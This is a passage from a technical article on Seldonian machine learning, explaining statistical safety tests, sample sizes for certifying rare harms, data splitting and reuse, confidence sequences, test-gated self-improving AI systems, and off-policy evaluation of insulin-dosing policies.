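Abraham also calculated how often each interval contains the true average for 3,321 distributions of those three values. Gaffke's interval contained it at least 95 per cent of the time for every distribution and sample size tested. For Student's t, the lowest figure was 6 per cent with 5 measurements, 12 per cent with 10 and 31 per cent with 30. Such failures occur when nearly all measurements are the same, because most samples then contain no variation and the t-test leaves no margin for error around the sample average.

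The t-test failed in the same way on the hospital's network, because its upper bound on the miss rate is zero when the sample contains no missed tumours. A larger sample helps only if it is large enough to contain several harms. Suppose the limit is 1 harm in 1,000 cases, δ is 5 per cent, and a model's true rate is just over the limit. The table shows how often each test would wrongly approve that model. The exact binomial test is the one that produced the earlier figure of 2,995 tumours.

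| Cases in the safety data | Expected harms | Approved by Student's t | Approved by the exact test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 6% | 5% |

Even with 3,000 cases, the t-test makes four times as many wrong approvals as the user allowed. This is partly because samples with few harms also have a small standard deviation, so the t-test's margin is narrowest in the samples that make the model look safer than it is.

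An unsafe model can pass the t-test or the bootstrap even when the sample has some variation, if the serious harms are missing from it. Suppose a user scores harm from 0 to 1 and wants an average of at most 0.0115. Most cases score close to 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but one case in 500 scores 1. The true average is then about 0.012, which is above the limit. A sample of 300 cases has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of the serious ones. When that happens, the t-test gives an upper bound of about 0.0105, and the model passes. It also passes with the bootstrap, which can only redraw values that are in the sample.

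Gaffke's bound for such a sample is about 0.02, so the model fails. The difference comes from the imaginary measurement of 1, which stands for serious harm that the sample may have missed. A user who knows that harm is rare and severe should therefore avoid the t-test and the bootstrap, even with thousands of cases.

### How many cases a rare harm requires

For yes-or-no outcomes, as Ming and colleagues note, Gaffke's bound equals the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the safety data contain no harm in n cases, that bound is

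U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

To certify with the exact bound that the rate of harm is below p, the user needs about ln(1/δ)/p harmless cases and no harmful ones, or about 3/p when δ is 5 per cent. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number is ln(1/δ)/(2p²). Making the limit ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many cases with the exact bound and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives the number of harmless cases needed when δ is 5 per cent.

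| Limit on the rate of harm | Exact binomial | Maurer and Pontil | Hoeffding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,609 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 86,075 | 150 million |

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the test requires about 150 million cases with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 30,000 with a tighter bound. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as coin flips, even though almost all the outcomes here are the same.

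No statistical method can reduce the required 29,956 cases. A model that harms 1 case in 10,000 has a probability of (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ of causing no harm in n cases, which is more than 5 per cent when n is below 29,956. A test that approved every model that caused no harm in that few cases would therefore approve this one more often than δ allows.

A stricter δ requires far fewer extra cases than a stricter limit. Lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the requirement from 29,956 cases to 69,075, about 2.3 times as many. For a very serious harm, a user who can make only one of these changes will need fewer cases to raise the confidence required for the same limit than to lower the limit tenfold.

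These figures assume a safety record with no harms, which even a good model may not achieve. A model that harms 1 case in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 29,956 cases without a harm. A model that harms 1 in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance. The exact bound can allow for some harms, but the user then needs more data. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 cases with one harm in the record, and about 63,000 with two. The user needs about 195,000 cases to give the model with half the permitted rate an 80 per cent chance of passing, and it can then cause up to 12 harms and still pass. The user has to set the number of cases before looking at the results, because adding cases after a failed test gives a bad model another chance to pass.

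Only cases in which the harm could occur count towards these totals. A network can miss a malignant tumour only in a patient who has one. If 1 scan in 200 shows a malignant tumour, a hospital that wants to certify a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 6 million scans to get 29,956 that show one. A doctor has to establish the correct diagnosis for each scan.

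## Choosing the model that goes to the test

The safety test's guarantee holds however the candidate was chosen, as long as the algorithm did not use the safety data to choose it. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020), which studies how to draw valid conclusions about something chosen using the same data, calls data splitting "selection-agnostic" for this reason. Candidate selection determines how often the user gets a solution rather than No Solution Found (NSF), and how well that solution performs.

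### Predicting the result of the test

The solution with the best score on the candidate data can fail the safety test. In the résumé problem, that solution is close to the least-squares line (2/3)x, whose gap between the groups is −0.67. If the employer has 10,000 past applicants and puts 8,000 in the safety data, the upper bound on −d(θ) − ε for this line will be about 0.60 when ε is 0.1. Because the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns NSF, and more data would only make that result more certain.

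The general algorithm in the *Science* paper's supplement therefore looks for the best solution among those it expects to pass. Thomas and colleagues set it out in three steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂.
2. Choose the θc that maximises the estimated performance f̂(θ, D₁), subject to: average of ĝ(θ, D₁) + 2 × t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ × σ̂/√n ≤ 0.
3. Return θc if the average of ĝ(θc, D₂) + t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ × σ̂/√n ≤ 0. Otherwise, return NSF.

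Step 3 is the safety test with Student's t. Step 2 predicts its result using the average and standard deviation from the candidate data. In both steps, n is the number of estimates the safety data will provide, because that number determines the margin in the test. The only other difference is that step 2 doubles the margin.

### Why the algorithm doubles the margin

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls the doubling "a hack". According to that page, the undoubled prediction can work well when the objective and the constraint are aligned. When they conflict, the algorithm overestimates the chance that its candidate will pass, probably because it has overfitted the candidate data, picking a solution that looks less harmful on those data than it is.

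Without doubling, the margin would be too small even if there were no overfitting. When the most accurate solution is unacceptable, the search picks the closest solution that is predicted to pass. In the example with 8,000 applicants in the safety data, the test's margin is about 0.044, so the search would pick a line with an estimated gap of −0.056. That line passes only if its gap on the safety data is also no larger than 0.056 in size. If both estimates are unbiased, the second is as likely to be larger as smaller, so the line would fail about half the time, however much data the employer had.

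With the doubled margin, the search stops at an estimated gap of −0.012, which leaves 0.044 to spare. Under a normal approximation, the line then has a 72 per cent chance of passing. The extra caution raises the line's mean squared error to about 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the most accurate line within the tolerance.

In the pseudocode for the résumé problem, the predicted margin is about 1.4 times the real one instead of double. The pseudocode predicts the margin from the number of applicants in the safety data, but the test uses pairs of applicants, and there are half as many pairs. A developer who copies the pseudocode can correct this by counting pairs in both places.

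### Searching with a barrier

Most optimisation methods need a single score for each solution, so Thomas and colleagues build the constraint into the score. In the résumé problem, the search minimises the following quantity:

- For a line that it predicts will pass, the mean squared error on the candidate data.
- For any other line, b² + U − ε, where U is the predicted upper bound on the size of the gap and b is the largest possible prediction error.

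No mean squared error can exceed b², so every line in the second group scores worse than every line in the first. If errors can be as large as 6, b² is 36, the least-squares line scores about 36.6, and a line with no gap scores about 1. The term U − ε helps the search find an acceptable line because it gets smaller as the gap narrows. Adding b² alone would only separate the two groups. Any large enough b will work, so the user does not have to tune this barrier as they would a penalty weight.

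With little data, the search may find no line that is predicted to pass. It then returns the line with the smallest predicted bound, and the algorithm tests that line. The line may still pass, because the real test uses the single margin.

For regression, Thomas and colleagues searched by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the score fastest. For classification, they used CMA-ES, a black-box method that draws a batch of solutions from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. CMA-ES needs no gradients, which is useful for classifiers because their accuracy changes in jumps as the weights change. RobinHood, the algorithm for single decisions described earlier, also uses CMA-ES.

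Thomas and colleagues say that the regression search takes far more computation than ordinary least squares. This caused no problems in their experiments, but they expect it could with very large data sets. A search that stops too early may produce a worse candidate, and therefore a worse solution or an NSF.

### How much data to hold back for the test

The regression algorithms use 20 per cent of the data to choose a candidate and 80 per cent to test it. RobinHood's experiments used 40 per cent to choose and 60 per cent to test. UMass Amherst lists the best split as an open problem. The algorithm chooses a poor candidate if it has too little candidate data, and even a good candidate fails if there is too little safety data, because the confidence bounds are too wide.

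The table shows this tradeoff in the résumé problem. It gives the approximate chance that the t-test version returns a line, assuming the averages are normally distributed, the prediction uses the full doubled margin, and the search finds the best-scoring line.

| Share used to choose the candidate | 10,000 applicants | 100,000 applicants |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 48% | 67% |
| 20% | 72% | 81% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% |
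| 80% | 19% | 96% |

With 10,000 applicants, using 80 per cent of them to choose the candidate leaves a margin of 0.088 in the safety test, so a line passes only if its gap on the safety data is below about 0.012. With 100,000 applicants, the margin is small under any of these splits, and a more reliable candidate matters more than a smaller margin. Using 80 per cent of the data to choose the candidate is slightly less accurate than using 20 per cent, with a mean squared error of about 0.96 rather than 0.93.

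A neural network may need more candidate data than these figures suggest. In the résumé problem, only the slope of the line affects the gap, whereas a search over thousands of weights has many more ways to overfit.

Researchers at UMass Amherst suggest treating the split between candidate data and safety data as an optimal stopping problem, in which candidate selection takes data from the safety set a little at a time until a stopping rule is met. The guarantee would still hold if the rule used only the data already taken, because the remaining data would still be independent of the candidate.

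A designer could also use the same data for selection and inference instead of splitting it. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* does this and widens the confidence intervals according to how strongly the selection depends on the data. The designer would need to know how sensitive the search is to changes in the data, which is hard to establish for a black-box search, and would lose the freedom to choose the candidate by any method.

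### Whether enough data always produces a solution

An algorithm is consistent if the probability that it returns a solution approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, provided that at least one solution satisfies the constraint by some margin. The margin is needed because if every acceptable solution had a g of exactly zero, a t-test with δ at 5 per cent would pass each of them only about 5 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data.

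Metevier and colleagues proved that RobinHood is consistent. Their proof assumes that at least one solution has a value of g below −ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. As the amount of data grows, the predicted bounds approach the true values of g, and the probability that the candidate's g is at most −ξ/2 approaches 1. The margin in the safety test also shrinks towards zero, and once it is well below ξ/2, the candidate almost always passes. The proof also assumes that the estimates converge to the true values, that certain functions are smooth, and that the search finds the best-scoring candidate, which a search over a neural network's weights may not do.

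*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) extends this proof to THEIA, a classification algorithm that limits the later effects of its predictions, such as political polarisation among a social media platform's users. THEIA also splits the data, selects one candidate and tests it.

Neither proof covers the general algorithm. The 2019 supplement and UMass Amherst's list of open problems both include the question of whether doubling the margin is enough to make the general algorithm consistent. According to the list, the research group designed its provably consistent algorithm specifically to make the proof easier.

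In the résumé problem, doubling the margin is not enough. If the search always stops exactly at the edge, the candidate has one margin to spare, which is 1.96 standard errors of the safety estimate. With a 20/80 split, the candidate data are a quarter the size of the safety data, so the candidate estimate has twice the standard error. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, safety standard errors. The chance of passing is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1.96/2.24, which is 81 per cent. More data shrink the spare margin and the errors at the same rate, so the employer would still get NSF about 19 per cent of the time, however much data it had.

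A larger multiple would mostly solve the problem. If the algorithm quadrupled the margin in its prediction, the line would pass the test more than 99 per cent of the time with large samples. With 100,000 applicants, this would raise the mean squared error from about 0.93 to 0.96. To bring the probability to 1, the designer could require the candidate to clear the limit by a fixed amount, but this would keep every solution slightly further from the limit than necessary. The version that uses Hoeffding's inequality needs a remedy much less, because its margin is many standard errors wide and doubling it leaves ample room for sampling error.

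### The résumé experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on the invented résumé data with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 per cent. They ran 200 trials at each sample size, from 100 to 1,000,000 applicants. For comparison, they ran ordinary least squares and penalised regression with weights of 2, 4 and 8.

As noted in the previous section, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. Both had failure rates below 5 per cent. The Hoeffding version had no failures in 200 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

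The other methods always returned a line. With penalised regression, the gap depended heavily on the weight. With few applicants, the gap was often above the limit, even with a weight that brought the average gap to about 0.1.

A heavier penalty cannot fix the problem with small samples. Even if the weight were large enough to close the gap completely among the applicants on file, the line's true gap would still exceed 0.1 about 62 per cent of the time with 100 applicants, 11 per cent of the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

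Such a penalty would keep the failure rate below 5 per cent from about 1,500 applicants upwards. Between 1,500 and 10,000 applicants, the t-test version of the Seldonian algorithm often returns nothing when a heavy penalty would usually have produced an acceptable line. But finding the 1,500 figure requires knowing the population. An employer with 1,500 résumés cannot know that the penalty is already reliable, and needs the additional data to show that the line is acceptable.

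Thomas and colleagues say that an employer with too little data should not drop the constraint and use least squares, but they mention a weaker standard for such cases. The algorithm would return a solution unless someone else could use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the solution breaks the limit. This reverses the burden of proof. Such an algorithm could return solutions with any amount of data, but they acknowledge that its guarantee would not be satisfying. With 100 applicants, it would usually allow a line with a gap of 0.3, three times the limit.

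The Seldonian lines were less accurate than least squares, mostly because the constraint raises the lowest possible mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. The algorithm's conservatism adds about 0.08 with 10,000 applicants, and this extra error shrinks as the data grow.

### Predicting students' grades

The second regression experiment used the records of the 43,303 Brazilian students from the classification experiment described earlier. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from the same exam scores. The user wanted the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05, with δ set to 5 per cent.

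Thomas and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting each student's grade with a model trained on all the other students. They compared the t-test version of their algorithm with least squares, a small neural network, a random forest and penalised regression. They also tested a combined version, which adds a penalty for discrimination to the objective and keeps the safety test.

| Method | Size of the gap in average error |
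|---|---:|
| Least squares | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Penalty, λ = 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 1.0 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women relative to men. A gap of 0.27 is large for these students because most of their grades are near the top of the scale. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms brought the gap within the limit, but their mean squared error was slightly higher. Thomas and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that predictions improved for every student.

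A plain penalty with λ = 1.0 also met the limit, with a gap of 0.04. Thomas and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a user cannot easily know the right weight in advance, and λ = 0.1 left the gap almost unchanged. This reply is persuasive, and the same objection to penalties came up in the résumé problem.

Their second reply is that, judging by the error bars, λ = 1.0 gave gaps above 0.05 with a probability greater than δ. The experiment cannot establish this. The error bars show how precisely it measured the average errors across students. They may allow for a true gap above 0.05, but they do not show how often a new training set would lead to such a gap. Any two of the 43,303 training sets share all but one of their students, so the experiment comes close to repeating a single trial.

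The same limitation applies to the quasi-Seldonian results. The algorithms returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but this is weak evidence about how often they would do so with new students, and almost no evidence about whether the failure rate stays below 5 per cent. The classification experiment is better evidence on both questions because it drew a new random training set for each trial.

Combining the penalty with the safety test is useful because an employer or university that tolerates a gap of 0.05 would usually prefer a smaller one. Without the penalty, the algorithm's gap moves towards that limit as the data grow. The penalty encourages a smaller gap, and the safety test still protects a user who sets the penalty's weight, λ, too low. With λ = 0.1, the penalty alone left a gap of 0.26, while the combined version left a gap of 0.03.

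Developers should not copy the penalty from the supplement's pseudocode. The supplement describes the penalty as proportional to the discrimination statistic, but the pseudocode averages the absolute differences |Zᵢ| between paired applicants. In the résumé problem, that average is 1.13 for the line with no gap and 1.00 for the least-squares line, so the penalty would favour the least-squares line, even though it discriminates. Taking the absolute value after averaging, as the supplement does in its formula for penalised regression, avoids this.

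## Testing several models, rerunning the algorithm and reusing data

A safety test at level δ covers one candidate, chosen without using the safety data. Users often want to compare several models, or they get No Solution Found (NSF), change a setting and try again. By the union bound, the probability of approving at least one unsafe model is at most the sum of the probabilities for each test. With δ at 5 per cent, testing 20 unsafe models on the same safety data raises that limit to 100 per cent, which is no guarantee.

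If the whole algorithm is run k times, the probability that at least one run returns an unacceptable solution is at most min{1, kδ}. For ten runs with δ at 5 per cent, this limit is 50 per cent. If every run uses fresh data and the runs are independent, the limit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Fresh data keep each test valid, but the chance of at least one unacceptable solution still grows with the number of runs.

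### Trying again after No Solution Found

Suppose the hospital's network fails the safety test because it misses three of the 2,995 malignant tumours in the safety data. An engineer looks at the three scans, adds similar ones to the training data and retrains. The new network catches those three tumours and passes, although its miss rate on new patients may have hardly changed. Even the limit of kδ no longer applies, because the engineer used the safety data to build the second network. UMass Amherst warns that after an NSF, the next run's safety test must use entirely new data.

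Information can leak even if the user never sees a scan. Suppose a user writes 100 classifiers that guess yes or no at random, and learns only whether each one is right on more than half of 1,000 held-out cases. The user reverses the answers of the classifiers that are not, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined classifier will be right on about 60 per cent of the held-out cases but only 50 per cent of new ones. A t-test on the held-out cases would typically put its accuracy above 57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

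*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the risk of reusing held-out data by counting the models a user might test. After a user receives k yes-or-no answers about the data, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, and so at most 2ᵏ models that the user might test next. If each would wrongly pass with probability β, then by the union bound the next model wrongly passes with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

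The count is much smaller for a user who learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass. They reach a tenth test only after nine NSFs in a row, so the safety data had no influence on which model comes tenth. Ten tests on the same data then have a total risk of at most 10δ. A user who plans for ten attempts can run each at 0.5 per cent and keep the total at 5 per cent. With the exact binomial test and a limit of 0.1 per cent, a network then has to detect 5,296 malignant tumours without a miss, instead of 2,995. Ten separate safety sets at the same level would require 52,960. UMass Amherst's rule still holds for a user who used all of δ on the first test or looked at the results in detail.

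### Testing a short list

If the user fixes a list of l models in advance, the algorithm can test each one at δ/l. By the union bound, the probability that all its approvals are correct is then at least 1 − δ. The algorithm can therefore use the same data to choose the best of the models that pass, without separate candidate data. Thomas and colleagues use the δ/l threshold in their reinforcement learning algorithm, with which they tested 27 insulin policies together.

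The table shows the cost for the hospital's limit of 0.1 per cent, with a total δ of 5 per cent.

| Models on the list | Level for each test | Tumours needed without a miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5,989 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9,899 |

Testing 20 models with a t-test takes about 2.9 times as much data as testing one model for the same margin. The t-test is also less reliable at the stricter significance levels needed for many models, because these levels depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation tends to be worst.

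### Testing in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start with a trained model and look for safe values of a setting, such as the score above which a classifier flags a scan. They test many values on the same data, using a method that keeps the probability of approving even one unsafe value within δ. One such method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the values. The user can then pick any approved value, even if they use the same data to choose.

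Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The user lists the values from most to least likely to be safe, without looking at the test data. The algorithm tests each value in that order at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe value only if it approves the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The total risk is therefore at most δ, however long the list is.

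Suppose the hospital considers 1,001 thresholds for its network, starting with one that flags every scan. Higher thresholds give fewer false alarms but miss more tumours. With scans of 2,995 malignant tumours, fixed-sequence testing approves every threshold below the first one that misses a tumour. With the Bonferroni correction, the hospital would need scans of 9,900 malignant tumours, with none missed, to approve a threshold.

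The weakness of testing in order is that one early failure prevents the algorithm from testing anything later on the list. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore describe two alternatives. The first starts at several points on the list, with a share of δ for each. The second passes a successful test's share of δ to related settings. In one image-classification experiment with δ at 10 per cent, the second method exceeded a risk limit in 10 per cent of trials, the maximum allowed. They also tried a single bound that holds for all settings at once, but it performed poorly.

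A Seldonian algorithm could use fixed-sequence testing by ranking several candidates on the candidate data. It would test the safest first, then move on to more accurate ones until one failed. This could produce a better solution without increasing δ, but it would not help a user whose first candidate fails.

### Choosing first or testing everything

Thomas and colleagues leave open when it is better to select one candidate and test it than to test all the candidates and choose among those that pass. Suppose the hospital has 5,989 malignant tumours and 20 finished networks. It can test every network on all the tumours at the 0.25 per cent level, or it can use 2,994 tumours to find the network with the fewest misses and the other 2,995 to test that network at the 5 per cent level.

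The table gives the chance that the hospital gets a good network. A good network misses 0.02 per cent of tumours, a bad one misses 0.2 per cent, and the networks' misses are independent of one another.

| The 20 networks | Choose one, then test it | Test all 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 good, 19 bad | 47% | 30% |
| 20 good | 55% | over 99% |

Choosing first works better when few networks are good, because testing all 20 uses most of δ on bad ones. When many are good, it is better to test them all, because only one has to pass. Real networks tend to miss the same difficult tumours, which reduces the advantage of testing them all. If all 20 good networks missed exactly the same tumours, the chance that at least one passes would fall from over 99 per cent to 30 per cent. An algorithm that searches over a neural network's weights has too many candidates to test them all, so it has to choose first.

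### Adding data for the same model

A **confidence sequence** lets the user add cases after a failed test and test again, which an ordinary confidence bound does not allow. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. So the user can check the bound after every new case and stop as soon as the model passes.

The betting method described earlier can produce such a sequence, because the δ limit on the gambler's chance of reaching 1/δ dollars applies throughout the game, not only at its end. Suppose the gambler bets that the network's miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. Each detected tumour adds 0.05 per cent to the gambler's money, and each missed one halves it. With δ at 5 per cent, the network passes when the gambler has 20 dollars. This takes 5,993 tumours if the network misses none, and about 1,385 more for each miss.

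A network that misses 0.02 per cent of tumours will eventually pass, after about 8,300 tumours on average. One that misses 0.1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever passing. The fixed test with 2,995 tumours needs less data, but the first network fails it 45 per cent of the time, and the hospital cannot then simply add more cases and test again.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) builds a confidence sequence by dividing the data into stages of increasing length and giving each stage a share of δ. The bounds are wider than ordinary ones. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), their width cannot shrink faster than √(log log t / t) after t cases, and a sequence that is tighter in large samples must be looser in small ones. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars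 and matrices* (2025) adds that sequences with the fastest possible rate tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. A user should therefore choose a sequence that is tight near the expected amount of data.

Thomas and colleagues suggest using confidence sequences to keep the total risk within δ over many runs. A sequence for one candidate solves only part of the problem, because each new candidate still needs its own share of δ.

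### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a user ask many questions about held-out data while revealing little about them. For each question, such as a model's error rate, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which the user could already calculate. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the held-out average with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which it stops answering questions.

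Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the amount of held-out data, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But for 100 questions, of which at most ten may reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out cases to guarantee a tolerance of 0.05 with a failure probability of 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,700 if the questions are fixed in advance. The theorem's figure is sufficient but may not be necessary, so Thresholdout may work with much less data, but a Seldonian algorithm that used less would not be covered by the guarantee.

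### Guarantees for a long series of updates

Recent work applies these ideas to AI systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts, code or weights, using a test to decide whether each revision replaces the current version. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use fresh data for each test and give test number k a level of δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ at 5 per cent, the levels are 2.5 per cent, 0.83 per cent, 0.42 per cent and so on, which add up to 5 per cent over an unlimited number of tests. A test uses up its share of δ even if it fails or is interrupted.

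In simulations with 40 rounds, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs using this method adopted at least one change that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when every test used a level of 5 per cent. Nearly all the difference came from changes with no effect, rather than harmful ones. The method also used more data and ended with worse performance, because later tests become very strict. One small improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing at a level of 5 per cent, but under 5 per cent at the level of the tenth test.

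*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that reuses one evaluation set and reveals only which revision, if any, the system adopted. REUSE divides δ among all the possible histories of decisions. With one candidate per round, for example, two adoptions can occur in nine rounds in only 36 ways, compared with 512 possible sequences of passes and failures. REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted revision is a true improvement.

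Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that revised a classifier over 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. With 2,000 evaluation cases, simply adopting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all adoptions. REUSE adopted no false improvements and achieved the same final gain in accuracy, about 7 percentage points. Dividing δ evenly also prevented false improvements, but gained only 2.35 points. The two methods probably also differed in which candidates they tested, because their error levels alone do not explain the difference in accuracy. If REUSE tests all eight candidates, its level after the first adoption is always stricter than the even division's. The experiment measured accuracy, and they leave safety constraints to future work.

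*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) extends the counting argument to several categories of task at once. Suppose a system has six categories, considers 50 revisions and adopts at most five. To keep every estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95 per cent probability, the paper's formulas require about 5,900 reused test items per category, or about 101,000 if every decision uses fresh items.

Other guarantees cover each update separately. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives each episode its own failure probability, so the user still has to add these up. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its guarantee for one update can be extended to a fixed number of updates.

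Repeated updates can also cause harm even when every test result is correct. If each new version is allowed to raise the rate of harm by up to 1 percentage point, the rate could be 10 points higher after ten updates. Hamm and Zhang prevent this by comparing each new version with the original, or with the best level reached so far in each category. In their simulations, comparing only with the current version let one category's score fall by as much as 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

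In other experiments, a language model revised its own prompt. Without a check on each category, at least one category's score fell more than 0.2 below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs, although all had recovered by the final prompt. Checking each category's score against its original or best level prevented such falls in all 30 runs. Checking against the current version also prevented them in 15 runs, but only about four revisions were adopted in each, too few for small losses to add up.

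## Constraints on policies that make sequences of decisions

Like the tutoring records described earlier, a patient's records show only what followed the decisions that were made. A policy that doses insulin adds a difficulty because it makes a sequence of decisions. A new policy would have given different doses, which would have changed the later glucose readings and therefore the later doses.

**Off-policy evaluation** is the task of predicting one policy's results from another policy's data. According to UMass Amherst, methods that put confidence bounds on these predictions are central to current Seldonian algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies.

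A **history**, H, records what the policy observed, what it did and what followed during one run of decisions. For insulin dosing, one history might cover one day. A **return**, r(H), is a number that scores a history, and it is higher for better outcomes. The **behaviour policy**, θ₀, is the policy that produced the data.

Thomas and colleagues ask the user for a second return, r′, chosen so that −r′(H) measures the harm in a history. The constraint function is

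g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

which is above zero when the new policy θ does more harm on average than the current one. If r′ is −1 for a history that contains the harm and 0 otherwise, g(θ) is the increase in the probability of harm, as with the labels described earlier. The algorithm can estimate the first expected value by averaging over the recorded histories, but it has no histories from θ with which to estimate the second.

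### Reweighting old histories

Importance sampling estimates the second expected value by giving more weight to the histories that the new policy would produce more often. The weight of a history is

w(H) = Pr(H | θ) / Pr(H | θ₀),

and the estimate from one history is w(H) × r′(H). To find its expected value, sum over every history h that the behaviour policy can produce:

E[w(H) r′(H) | θ₀] = Σ Pr(h | θ₀) × [Pr(h | θ) / Pr(h | θ₀)] × r′(h) = Σ Pr(h | θ) r′(h).

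If the sum includes every history that θ can produce, the right-hand side is E[r′(H) | θ], so the estimate is unbiased. Each history therefore gives one unbiased estimate of g(θ), namely (1 − w(H)) × r′(H), which the algorithm can use in the safety test.

Calculating the weight does not require a model of the patient's body. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy takes each action, and the probability of each response to it. The responses depend on the actions taken and not on which policy chose them, so those factors cancel. For a history with T decisions,

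w(H) = the product, for t = 1 to T, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) and π₀(a | s) are the probabilities that the new policy and the behaviour policy take action a after observing s.

Suppose the current policy chooses a high or low dose once a day and picks the high dose 20 per cent of the time, while the new policy would pick it 60 per cent of the time. High-dose days get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and low-dose days get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If blood sugar falls too low on 10 per cent of high-dose days and 2 per cent of low-dose days, the weighted rate is 0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 6.8 per cent, which is the rate the new policy would produce. The rate under the current policy is 3.6 per cent.

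### Overlap and known probabilities

Importance sampling requires **overlap**, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Without overlap, the estimate is biased, and the direction of the bias depends on how the user scores outcomes. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and proved that missing overlap can then only lower the estimate of a policy's performance on average, so a lower bound on that performance remains valid.

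Scoring harm as −1 and everything else as 0 has the opposite effect. If the new policy always gives a dose that no patient has received, every recorded history gets a weight of zero, and the estimated harm is zero. The user can avoid this by adding 1 to every score, so that a harmless history scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0. This leaves g unchanged, but the new policy now appears to produce no harmless histories, so it fails the test.

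The choice of scores also matters when the two policies overlap only slightly. Suppose the current policy gives a high dose on 1 per cent of days, the new policy would give it every day, and the high dose causes harm 10 per cent of the time. The user will accept harm on 5 per cent of days and has 100 days of data. If harm is scored as −1, the new policy passes a t-test about 90 per cent of the time, because most samples contain no harmful high-dose day. If harmless days are scored as 1 instead, it passes about 0.2 per cent of the time.

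The algorithm must also know the probability with which the behaviour policy took each action. Software can record these probabilities, but a doctor who chooses doses by judgement cannot supply them. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes that an analyst can estimate them from the data. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimated probabilities often give more accurate results than the true ones, because they correct for actions that happened to come up too often in the sample. But every weight then depends on the whole data set, so the weighted estimates lack the independence that the usual confidence bounds require.

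Estimated probabilities can also be wrong if the doctor acted on something missing from the records, such as a patient's plan to exercise. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the probabilities are known, importance sampling needs no further correction, even if unrecorded factors affect the outcomes.

### How weights grow over long sequences

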